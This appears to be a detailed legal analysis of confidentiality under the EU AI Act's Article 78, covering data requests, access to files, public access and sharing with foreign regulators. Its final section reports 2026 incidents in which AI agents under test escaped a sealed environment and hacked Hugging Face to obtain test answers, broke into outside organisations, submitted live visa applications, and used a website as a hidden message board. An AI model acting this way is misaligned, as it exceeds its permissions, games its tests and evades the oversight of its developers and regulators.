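Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk and exercise their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The necessity test applies to requests, so it has little effect on incident reports, which developers must file without being asked. It would matter if the AI Office requested a model's weights, because a developer could argue that supervised access would be enough.

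Article 78(4) preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. It also preserves companies' duties to provide information under national criminal law. An authority therefore cannot cite Article 78 to withhold a document that another provision obliges it to share. Paragraph 4 probably does not create a new power to share, because it only leaves other rules unaffected. The AI Office still needs a provision such as Article 75(3) before it sends model documentation to authorities in The Hague.

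The reference to warnings matters in an emergency. If a model used in hospitals starts recommending lethal doses, an authority with the power to issue warnings can tell hospitals to stop using it, and would rarely need to publish the technical cause.

### The narrow duty to consult

Article 78(3) gives the authority that supplied a document some control over it, but in very few cases. Anyone disclosing information that authorities exchanged in confidence must first consult the national authority it came from and the *deployer*, the organisation using the AI system. This duty applies only when police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use a high-risk system for biometrics, law enforcement or migration, and when disclosure would jeopardise public and national security.

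Suppose Germany's authority sends the AI Office a confidential report on a faulty hiring tool, and the Office wants to publish part of it. Paragraph 3 does not require the Office to consult Germany, because no police or border authority is involved. If the report concerned facial recognition used by the police, and publication would endanger security, the Office would have to consult both the German authority and the police force. It would not need their consent, but paragraph 1 would still require it to protect national security.

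A lawyer for the German authority could argue that the two conditions apply only to consulting the deployer, so the Office must always consult the authority that supplied the document. The grammar allows this reading, but the rest of the paragraph also deals with law enforcement and migration, which favours the narrower one.

Even on the wider reading, paragraph 3 protects only national authorities. If the AI Office sent a developer's test results to Germany, there would be no "originating national competent authority", so the paragraph would not require Germany to consult the Office. It also gives the developer no right to be consulted, unless the developer is also the deployer.

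The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital components, has a much stronger rule. In the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, nobody may disclose information that authorities have exchanged in confidence without the "prior agreement" of the authority that supplied it. The rule covers every kind of product and applies whether or not disclosure would threaten security. Once it takes effect on 11 December 2027, Germany could block publication of a confidential report it had supplied about a flaw in a home router, but it might not be consulted about one on a hiring tool.

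The stronger rule makes it safer for an authority to share information before it has finished its own investigation, but one reluctant authority could keep useful information from the public. The Cyber Resilience Act reduces that risk by preserving authorities' ability to exchange information and issue warnings, much as Article 78(4) does.

### Outside experts and access to the file

Confidential documents also reach people outside government. Experts may test models for the European Commission, and a developer facing a fine is entitled to see the evidence. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for both. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

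When the Commission evaluates a model, it may ask for source code, model weights and all the access that the developer's own employees have, which can expose the company's most valuable secrets. It may also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did, so the tests are kept confidential as well as the model.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's security arrangements and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and commit to keeping information confidential under Article 78. The EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy, which still binds officials after they leave office, also covers them. A developer may object that an expert lacks independence or expertise, and the Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets. The clause on dismissal after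 a developer's objection cites the wrong paragraph, but its meaning is clear enough.

The rules on evidence apply once the Commission has sent a developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to respond and may ask for access to the file. The March draft, described in CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), gave developers at least 14 days to respond.

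That file may contain a competitor's secrets. Suppose the Commission is investigating developer A's monitoring of its models and, for comparison, obtains developer B's account of a similar failure. If the preliminary findings mention B's document, A's employees can see a version without B's business secrets. A's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the full text. A must give the Commission their names in advance, and they may not tell A what the document contains. If one of them takes a job with A or another company in the same markets within three years of the end of the investigation, the Commission must be told promptly.

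In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers, if the likely harm to B outweighs A's need for it. A has no right to see letters between the AI Office and national authorities, or their internal documents. The Dutch authority can therefore give the Office a frank opinion of A without expecting A's lawyers to read it. However, the Commission may still use whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

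B also has to take steps to protect its own information. The Commission can require B to mark what it considers confidential, justify each claim, and supply a non-confidential version with a short description of every redaction. If B doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A developer that marks every page confidential without giving reasons could therefore end up with less protection than one that carefully marks a few paragraphs.

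If the Commission rejects a confidentiality claim, it warns B that it intends to disclose the passage. Suppose it does so on 1 March 2027. B then has a week to object. If B objects and the Commission notifies it of a reasoned decision on 15 March, the Commission cannot disclose the passage before 22 March, which gives B time to ask the EU's General Court to suspend the decision.

These protections cover information that the Commission obtained for formal proceedings. An incident report that B filed months earlier, when no proceedings were open, depends on Article 78 and the general rules on public access.

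The Commission has drafted a second regulation, for its proceedings on AI systems. Rijo (2026) reported in October, in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, that it would likewise give companies access to the file only through outside advisers. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supports these safeguards but asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. The request is reasonable, because a small company that complains about a large developer may fear losing access to the developer's model.

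### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models creates no separate secrecy regime. The standard model documentation form in its transparency chapter marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or the companies that build on the model. Developers keep the completed form and give authorities the relevant items only when the AI Office asks for them, for itself or on behalf of a national authority. Each request may cover only items that are strictly necessary at the time.

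The form's introduction cites Article 78 and reminds recipients to respect trade secrets and keep the information secure. This reminder covers only the form, but the most revealing documents are those required by the code's safety chapter. Developers that sign that chapter send the AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks before release, and later report any serious incidents. Article 78 protects these documents directly, so it matters little that the reminder appears in another chapter.

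The code also commits developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that "necessary" here means needed to reduce risks. A developer that has published its main test results will find it hard to argue later that they are a trade secret.

### Public access under Regulation 1049/2001

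The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the EU's general law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, applies to the reports it holds. Any EU citizen, and any person or company based in the Union, may request a document that the Commission has written or received. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. It may also grant requests from others, who have no right of access under the regulation.

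The Commission must refuse to release a document if disclosure would undermine public security, defence, international relations or personal privacy. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. An explanation of how to remove a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons would come under public security, so no public interest could justify releasing it. The name of a product that failed might be only a commercial matter, and a journalist could argue that patients need to know it. If only part of a report is protected, the Commission must release the rest.

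The EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided whether officials must examine each AI incident report before refusing public access or can refuse access to the whole category. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), the Court let the Commission presume that the documents in a cartel file were confidential, partly because wider public access would undermine the special rules on who may see such files. Regulation 2026/1755 restricts access in a similar way, so the same presumption may well apply to the file in a case about an AI model. The argument is weaker for an ordinary incident report. In *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), the Court rejected a drug company's claim that a general presumption protected its clinical study report, and held that the company had to show specifically how publication would harm it.

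Regulation 1049/2001 also provides some of the protection that Article 78(3) lacks. The Commission must consult a developer before releasing its document, unless it is already clear whether the document should be released. A member state may ask the Commission to get its agreement before releasing a document that originated with that state, whether the document concerns a hiring tool or a police system. However, the Court held in *Sweden v Commission* (2007) that the state must justify any objection under the regulation's own grounds for refusal.

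The regulation does not cover copies held by national authorities. If the AI Office sends a developer's test results to a Swedish authority, Swedish law governs any request to that authority for access. The authority would normally have to consult the Commission about a document that originated with the Commission, but test results written by the developer may not count. The main safeguard is that Article 78 also binds the Swedish authority, so it does not need a new legal basis for secrecy each time a document crosses a border within the Union. However, Article 78 requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", so national rules can still affect how a court decides a close case.

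### The criticism that Article 78 confuses regulators with the public

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the Maltese lawyer Gauci argues that the AI Act does not distinguish between public disclosure and confidential disclosure to regulators. Publication can expose a trade secret to competitors, while a regulator can read the same document under a duty of secrecy. Gauci thinks that treating the two alike lets companies delay inspections by claiming secrecy, and that authorities will have to go to court before they can see the evidence. His proposed reforms include secure rooms for examining algorithms and a 30-day limit for companies to justify their secrecy claims.

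Article 78(1) governs how authorities handle information they have already obtained. It does not entitle a company to withhold information from them, and a model developer that refuses a valid demand under Article 91 because the answer contains trade secrets risks a fine. Article 78(4) preserves exchanges of information between authorities. Gauci misquotes Article 78 as providing that protection "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement"; the article does not contain those words.

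Regulation 2026/1755 also supplies some of the procedure that Gauci found missing. Outside advisers receive the full document, while the company under investigation receives a redacted one. The Commission can set a deadline for justifying secrecy claims and disregard those that a company fails to justify.

The criticism still partly holds. The act does not define "strictly necessary", so a developer can still dispute how much the AI Office may request. Gauci is also concerned with national regulators, but the new procedure binds only the Commission, and only when it deals with model developers. A national authority that faces a secrecy claim from the maker of a hiring tool has to rely on its own country's procedures, so the same claim might delay an inspection for months in one member state and a few days in another.

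## When the EU may share confidential information with foreign regulators

Article 78's duty of secrecy applies to a document wherever it goes in the EU, but it does not bind agencies in Washington, Sacramento or London. To send one of them a developer's incident report, the AI Office must meet the conditions in Article 78(5), which governs exchanges with third countries. The Commission already holds material that American authorities might want. On 6 December it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its questions about AI agents that had attacked other organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

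### The five conditions

The text published by the Future of Life Institute lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with another country on five conditions:

- The exchange is necessary.
- It accords with the relevant provisions of international and trade agreements.
- The recipient is a regulatory authority of a third country.
- The EU side has concluded a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement.
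- The arrangement guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality.

Even then the Commission only "may" share, so a foreign regulator cannot insist on seeing anything.

Paragraph 5 does not specify what the exchange must be necessary for. The safest reading is that the exchange must help the AI Office apply the AI Act. Suppose attackers use a model to shut down a German hospital, and an American agency has tested the same model. The Office may need to describe the failure and ask whether the agency saw it too, but it would rarely need to send the developer's whole file. A wider reading would also count the American agency's needs. The word "exchange" gives this reading some support, since few agencies will keep giving information if they get none back.

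The condition about trade agreements was added during the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 proposal had the same paragraph, then numbered 70(4), without the condition. A later draft on Algolia's *Article 70* page includes it, still under the old number. The EU probably doesn't need a treaty that provides for the exchange, because the text requires compliance only with "relevant" provisions, and if no agreement has any, the Commission has nothing to comply with. The condition matters more as a limit on sharing. For example, the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement obliges its members to protect trade secrets, although passing one to an authority that keeps it secret would be unlikely to breach that duty.

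The AI Act does not define "regulatory authority". The parallel clause in the Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted later the same year, allows exchanges with "relevant authorities" of third countries (text published by Hannes Snellman). That wording would cover a testing institute or an intelligence agency. The AI Act's narrower wording suggests that the recipient must have some power to make or enforce rules.

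It is unclear whether third countries or their authorities must conclude the arrangement, because the words "with which they have concluded" can refer to either. On the first reading, an arrangement with a New York agency would not count unless the United States itself had concluded it. The second reading fits regulators' usual practice of exchanging letters with their foreign counterparts.

"Guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality" is the hardest condition to satisfy. In *Schrems* (2015), a case about personal data, the EU's Court of Justice held that an "adequate" level of protection abroad must be essentially equivalent to the EU's own. A developer could ask a court to apply the same standard to its trade secrets. The Commission would reply that *Schrems* rested on the fundamental right to data protection, and that EU lawmakers ask for equivalence explicitly when they want it.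 For example, Solvency II, the directive on insurance supervision, requires foreign secrecy guarantees "at least equivalent" to its own.

Whichever standard applies, a promise to try to keep information confidential is not enough. The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is typical of such promises. Each side is "expected" to keep the other's information confidential, subject to its own laws, and "will seek" to give reasonable notice before disclosing it. This clause would not protect a document that a journalist had a legal right to see. An arrangement can guarantee secrecy only if the recipient's own law lets it refuse disclosure.

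### Consent, notice and later use

Article 78(5) does not require anyone to obtain the developer's consent to the exchange or to notify the developer of it. It also does not expressly limit what the foreign regulator may do with the information. A developer that reports an incident to the EU could first learn that the US government has a copy of the report when the developer receives a subpoena.

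Older case law may fill part of the gap on notice. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), the Court of Justice held that the Commission must hear a company, and give it time to go to court, before showing its business secrets to a complainant. A foreign regulator is not a complainant and promises secrecy, but the Court extended the idea to a public authority in *SEP v Commission* (1994). A Dutch electricity company feared that the Commission would pass a gas contract to the Dutch government, which had a stake in one of the company's suppliers. The Court said that if a company expressly claims secrecy against a particular authority, the Commission must give it a reasoned decision, which the company can challenge, before sending the document to that authority.

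A developer worried about one recipient should therefore take the simple precaution of naming that recipient in the report and explaining the harm a transfer would do, because a general "confidential" stamp gives a court much less information.

The missing limit on use is more serious. Under Solvency II, a member state may send another member state's information to a third country only with the originating state's express agreement and, where appropriate, only for the purposes that state agreed to. The AI Act leaves such terms to whoever drafts the arrangement. If the drafters leave out a limit on use, a file that the AI Office sent abroad to help explain an accident could be used as evidence in a prosecution or passed to a trade negotiator.

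Member states can also use paragraph 5. Suppose the AI Office has given the Dutch authority a developer's test results for an investigation, and the Netherlands has its own arrangement with a foreign regulator. The Dutch authority could apparently forward the results to that regulator without consulting the Office, because the narrow duty to consult in Article 78(3) protects only national authorities.

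### Who could receive the information

CAISI is the obvious American counterpart, but it probably does not qualify as a regulatory authority, because it tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot order a company to do anything. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The Commission could point out that CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which regulates through export controls, and that the AI Act does not specify what the authority must regulate. That argument is reasonable, but it would make the whole department the recipient of the confidential information, including the officials who decide which foreigners may use American models.

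CAISI's position has also become less settled. Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no head, was publishing no reports and had moved closer to the White House. These changes don't prevent CAISI from keeping information confidential, but they make it harder for the AI Office to judge who would read a file it sent there.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, fits the wording better. It is clearly a regulatory authority, and under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 it can refuse to release material if the foreign agency that supplied it asked for confidentiality. But its job is to police unfair and deceptive commercial practices, so an exchange would be "necessary" only in some cases, such as when a developer had misled customers about a model's safety.

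Cal OES and the New York office raise a different problem because they belong to states within a federation, and a strict reading of "third country" would exclude a state such as California. EU practice in insurance suggests a broader reading. American states, not the federal government, supervise most insurers, and the 2017 EU-US insurance agreement includes a model memorandum for exchanging confidential information between European and state supervisors. One of those state supervisors is New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the New York office.

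The New York office could therefore reasonably be considered a regulatory authority of a third country. Cal OES qualifies less clearly, because it is an emergency agency that collects reports and leaves penalties to the Attorney General. Neither could easily guarantee that a file from the EU would stay secret. California's exemption covers only reports submitted under SB 53, and New York's often would not apply because many European files will concern events that are not *critical safety incidents*. Both agencies would then have to rely on their states' general protections for trade secrets.

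A state would also have to consider the US Constitution's restriction on agreements with foreign powers, which is not absolute. In *United States v. California* (2020), a federal trial court rejected the Trump administration's challenge to California's agreement with Quebec to link their carbon permit markets. A promise to keep documents secret does far less than that agreement did, but a court might still object if the state seemed to be running its own foreign policy on AI.

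The UK AI Security Institute does not meet the requirement that a recipient be "regulatory", although it could easily keep the information confidential. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares the institute with the EU's AI Office and finds that the AI Office supports the application of rules and investigates possible infringements, while the institute does neither. On confidentiality, British freedom of information law exempts confidential information obtained from other states and international organisations, as well as information whose release would be an actionable breach of confidence.

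The Commission could instead make an arrangement with a British regulator, such as the communications regulator Ofcom, and permit it to consult the institute's scientists. That would comply with the text as long as the regulator needed the information for its own work and did not just pass it on to the institute. In March, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described a bill to create a central AI authority in the UK, which would be a more natural recipient if the bill passed.

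The EU could share confidential information most easily with a future US federal regulator, which each of the three main bills before Congress would create in the Commerce Department. The remaining question would be whether that regulator could keep the information secret. Congress could settle this with one sentence exempting foreign regulators' information from the Freedom of Information Act. Without that exemption, the regulator would have to rely on Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information and may not cover a plain account of an accident.

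| Possible recipient | Regulatory authority? | Of a third country? | Can it guarantee secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Probably not | Yes | Only in part, under general exemptions |
| FTC | Yes | Yes | Largely, under its own statute |
| New York office | Yes | Probably | Doubtful for files outside its exemption |
| Cal OES | Doubtful | Probably | Doubtful |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Yes | Probably |
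| Future US federal regulator | Yes | Yes | Depends on the statute |

### What cooperation exists now

All of these candidates currently fail for a simpler reason. No confidentiality arrangement designed for AI Act information is publicly known, with any country.

The closest arrangement is an administrative one with Singapore from November 2024. MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), an announcement by Singapore's digital ministry, says it covers exchanges of expertise and best practices, joint tests of general-purpose models, and shared research. The announcement does not mention company files, and it says exchanges may include think tanks and businesses, which would be unusual for a channel that carries trade secrets.

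The AI Office has had less contact with the United States. In July 2024 it opened a technical dialogue with CAISI's predecessor. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* lists three topics: the labelling of AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure, and AI for social good, with weather modelling as the main example of the last. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dialogue was part of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers that is no longer active, and that in April 2026 the Commission was in talks with Washington about a new dialogue on digital technologies and markets.

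Joint testing has gone further. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the Office and two other members of the network of AI safety institutes tested AI agents for the exercise's cybersecurity strand. Institutes can do this without disclosing developers' confidential reports, because each can test a model it has access to and compare methods and scores.

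The Office can also share information that isn't confidential. For example, it could tell the British institute that it had received several reports of agents evading monitoring software, without naming the companies or explaining the technique. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend a regular channel of this kind for incidents, with a guide to the differences in definitions, while each side keeps the most sensitive cases to itself. They warn that every extra recipient of secret information adds a place from which it could be stolen. But there are so few frontier developers that a summary which hides the company's identity may be too vague to help.

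A 2007 agreement between the EU and the United States on protecting each other's classified information might cover a small group of documents. If the Commission classified part of an incident report, such as an account of how a model helped to design a pathogen, it could argue that a confidentiality arrangement already existed for that part. The Commission would still need a regulatory authority to send that part to, and it could not classify a document merely to protect a company's commercial secrets.

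### What medicines regulators had to do

In September 2003 the Commission and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) exchanged letters with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which each side promised to protect the other's confidential information. The agencies extended the arrangement and in 2010 made it indefinite. Letters were enough because both sides already had laws on the secrecy of drug companies' files.

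Even so, sharing the most sensitive material took much longer. The FDA's rules let it give foreign counterparts confidential commercial information if they promised in writing not to release it, but it generally needed the company's permission to send trade secrets about manufacturing. A 2012 law let the FDA share trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments that showed they could protect them. It also let the FDA withhold certain drug information it received from abroad. After a new commitment with the Commission and the EMA in August 2017, the FDA could send full inspection reports.

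The order of events is useful for AI. The letters came first, but trade secrets were shared only after Congress changed the law, and fourteen years passed between the first letters and the full reports. The two sides also do the same job. The FDA inspects factories and licenses medicines. In the EU, national authorities carry out inspections, which the EMA coordinates, and the Commission grants EU-wide licences on the EMA's recommendation. Each side can therefore use the other's inspection reports immediately. The AI Office has no US counterpart that does the same job.

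### What competition authorities learned

The Commission signed a competition agreement with the United States in September 1991. The agreement lets the authorities tell each other about cases, coordinate their timing and discuss their theories, but neither side has to provide information that its own law forbids it to disclose. EU competition law protects what companies hand over in an investigation, so the Commission generally cannot send a confidential file to the FTC or the Justice Department unless the company waives that protection.

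The Commission first concluded the agreement on its own. France challenged that act, and in *France v Commission* (1994) the Court of Justice annulled it because only the Council could conclude a binding agreement of that kind. The Council and the Commission approved the agreement properly in 1995. Article 78(5) refers to "arrangements" and so may allow something less formal, but in *Council v Commission* (2016) the Court held that the Commission had needed the Council's approval even for a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland. If the AI Office exchanged letters with a foreign regulator on its own authority, a developer could argue that the arrangement was void and the transfer illegal.

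A full agreement can let authorities share evidence from their investigations without the company's consent. The EU-Swiss competition agreement, signed in May 2013 and effective from December 2014, allows this under strict conditions. Both authorities must be investigating the same or related conduct, and the request must be in writing. The recipient may use the evidence only for the purpose stated in the request, and not to punish individuals. Neither authority may send statements that a company made to obtain leniency or a settlement unless the company agrees in writing.

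A drafter of an AI arrangement could borrow most of this. The exception for leniency statements is especially relevant because incident reports are also a company's account of its own failures, and companies would write them less candidly if a foreign enforcer might read them. The analogy is imperfect, since leniency is voluntary and incident reporting is not, but the law cannot compel companies to be candid in a report to the same extent as it can compel them to file one.

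### Waivers

A developer need not wait for any of this, because it can consent to the sharing. Merging companies routinely sign waivers that let named authorities discuss their confidential documents, usually because they want a quick decision and do not want EU and US authorities to demand incompatible remedies. The US authorities published a model waiver in 2013.

A developer's consent should also allow sharing under Article 78, even with CAISI, because paragraph 5 is best read as a rule for sharing without the owner's permission. Once the developer agrees that a particular agency may read its report, the developer's trade secrets are no longer a reason to withhold it. The AI Office would still have to consider public security and any continuing investigation before sending anything, because those interests do not belong to the developer.

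Suppose attackers use a model to disable a German hospital's network on 1 March 2027 and patients are seriously harmed. The developer reports this to the AI Office on 3 March. CAISI tested the same model in January. On 5 March, the developer signs a letter allowing the two bodies to discuss the report and the January results until 30 June, solely to understand this incident. The developer also asks CAISI for a written promise of confidentiality before the bodies share any information, which strengthens CAISI's case for withholding the report if a journalist later requests it. Officials can then compare their evidence within a week of the attack.

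Even if the developer sends both agencies the same report, they still need the waiver to talk freely about follow-up questions. The waiver should leave out legally privileged documents, and also employees' names, because EU data protection law has separate rules on sending personal data abroad.

Companies have reasons to refuse to waive confidentiality. A merging company needs the authorities' approval, but a developer that has just reported an accident may see a second agency only as more trouble. Full waivers are less common in cartel cases, where the company expects punishment and private lawsuits, than in mergers. An incident report is more like a cartel case than a merger. Developers will probably be more willing to grant waivers when an outsider attacked them than when their own safeguards failed, so regulators will get less information about the incidents they could learn the most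 from.

### American limits on sending information abroad

Developers cannot freely release some information, because US export controls cover "technology" as well as goods. "Technology" means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending it to Brussels is an export, and so is showing it to a foreign national in California.

The government used these powers on 12 June 2026 to order Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026). Anthropic suspended both models for all users (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, The Irish Times, 2026).

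An order on those terms would bar the AI Office's evaluators from the model. It would not obviously stop Anthropic from reporting that a model had caused an accident on a given date, because such a report gives nobody access to the model. Detailed technical reports fall between these two cases. A page explaining how a model evades monitoring might count as controlled technology if the model itself is controlled, and a careful company would ask for a licence before sending it. Waiting for the licence could conflict with a developer's duty to report to the Office "without undue delay".

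The barrier can be temporary. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that European authorities had obtained access to the model. But a delay of months is nearly as bad as a refusal for an incident investigation.

Classified findings are harder to share. CAISI's agreements cover national security testing, and Digital Policy Alert notes that developers may give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. If those tests show that a model can help with a weapon, the US government may classify the result. The developer's cleared staff could not then repeat it to the AI Office, and a waiver from the company would not help, because the government controls the information. The 2007 agreement gives the US government a way to share the result but does not require it to. A European regulator might therefore assess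 a model without knowing the most alarming finding about it.

Politics has added to these legal limits. In February 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed large technology companies for their communications with foreign governments about online speech rules, and in July it published a report that used non-public documents about the EU's Digital Services Act. In August FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned American companies that weakening Americans' privacy or security to satisfy European or British rules could break US law. Neither case concerned AI accidents, but the subpoenas show that Congress can obtain and publish a company's correspondence with the EU, and Ferguson leads the agency that best fits the wording of Article 78(5).

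Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*). *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) lists unpredictable American policy among the barriers to closer cooperation, along with Washington's limited flexibility towards European interests and European countries' positions on China. Unpredictability is a particular problem for secrecy because an arrangement has to protect a document for years after the officials who signed the arrangement have left.

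### The EU's position

European leaders have asked for more cooperation throughout. After the June order, the Commission warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners, and its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She also concluded that Europe needed to depend less on foreign technology. Two days later, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told G7 leaders that Europe and the US had to be strong partners in AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*.

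By the autumn the Commission was seeking an international agreement despite American opposition. Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies, and the EU backed a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Democrats' victory in the November midterms raised hopes in Brussels. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time, according to a Financial Times report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In the same report, Virkkunen argued that incidents like the Hugging Face attack are often international and likely to recur.

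These efforts do not yet include a public proposal for a confidentiality arrangement under Article 78(5), which would be a much smaller undertaking than a global pact. Article 78(5) also would not let the Commission send confidential files to the monitoring body that the EU supports, because it covers regulatory authorities of third countries, not international organisations. The EU would have to write the power to share these files into the treaty that created the body, or amend the AI Act.

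## One set of incidents before several governments: the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. California's reporting law was then about seven months old, and the AI Office was days away from gaining its enforcement powers.

OpenAI announced its incident on 21 July. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, two models escaped from a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's servers to find the answers to a security test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own runs and announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

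### Who learned what, and when

European Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that the two companies had informed them of both incidents "bilaterally" before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported the same day that the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies.

In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies until October, when Virkkunen said it had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). The Commission says its panel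 of independent scientific experts held a special meeting on 9 October on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Uuk reports that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

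On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" so far, according to Stanciuc, though some outlets had been calling the requests an investigation since October.

In California, the public record begins with OpenAI, which by 25 August was asking the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). Two weeks later, Pho reported the state's view that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Newsom then ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

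On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). That allegation does not depend on OpenAI having failed to report the hack, so California could sue over an incident that its reporting law did not cover.

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-ins, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Anthropic nevertheless told the federal government about a separate episode. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form, and the model instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. After Anthropic published this in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence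 official, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

On 14 October, the FTC used its own powers to send OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Authorities learned of some other incidents late, or from outsiders. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

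A week later, a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not formally reported it (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI also had not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board.

Australia had even less warning. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month to tell the government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

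### What is not publicly known

Several facts that would matter to a regulator are missing from the public record:

- whether Cal OES received any report about these incidents, even a voluntary one
- whether either company mentioned the break-ins in the internal-use summaries that large developers send to Cal OES
- what OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face, and on which day
- whether Anthropic filed a formal serious-incident report or only briefed the Commission
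- when OpenAI first learned what its agents had done on RubyGems
- whether any American authority has exchanged information about the incidents with the AI Office

California's first yearly summary, due in 2027, may partly answer the question about Cal OES, though without naming companies.

### Whether the state laws required a report

Nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face, and no public account puts the damage near $1 billion. The only one of California's triggers that could still apply is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring.

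A lawyer could argue that this trigger applies because OpenAI had sealed the test environment to contain the models, and the models defeated that control. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack, so the exception may not cover this test.

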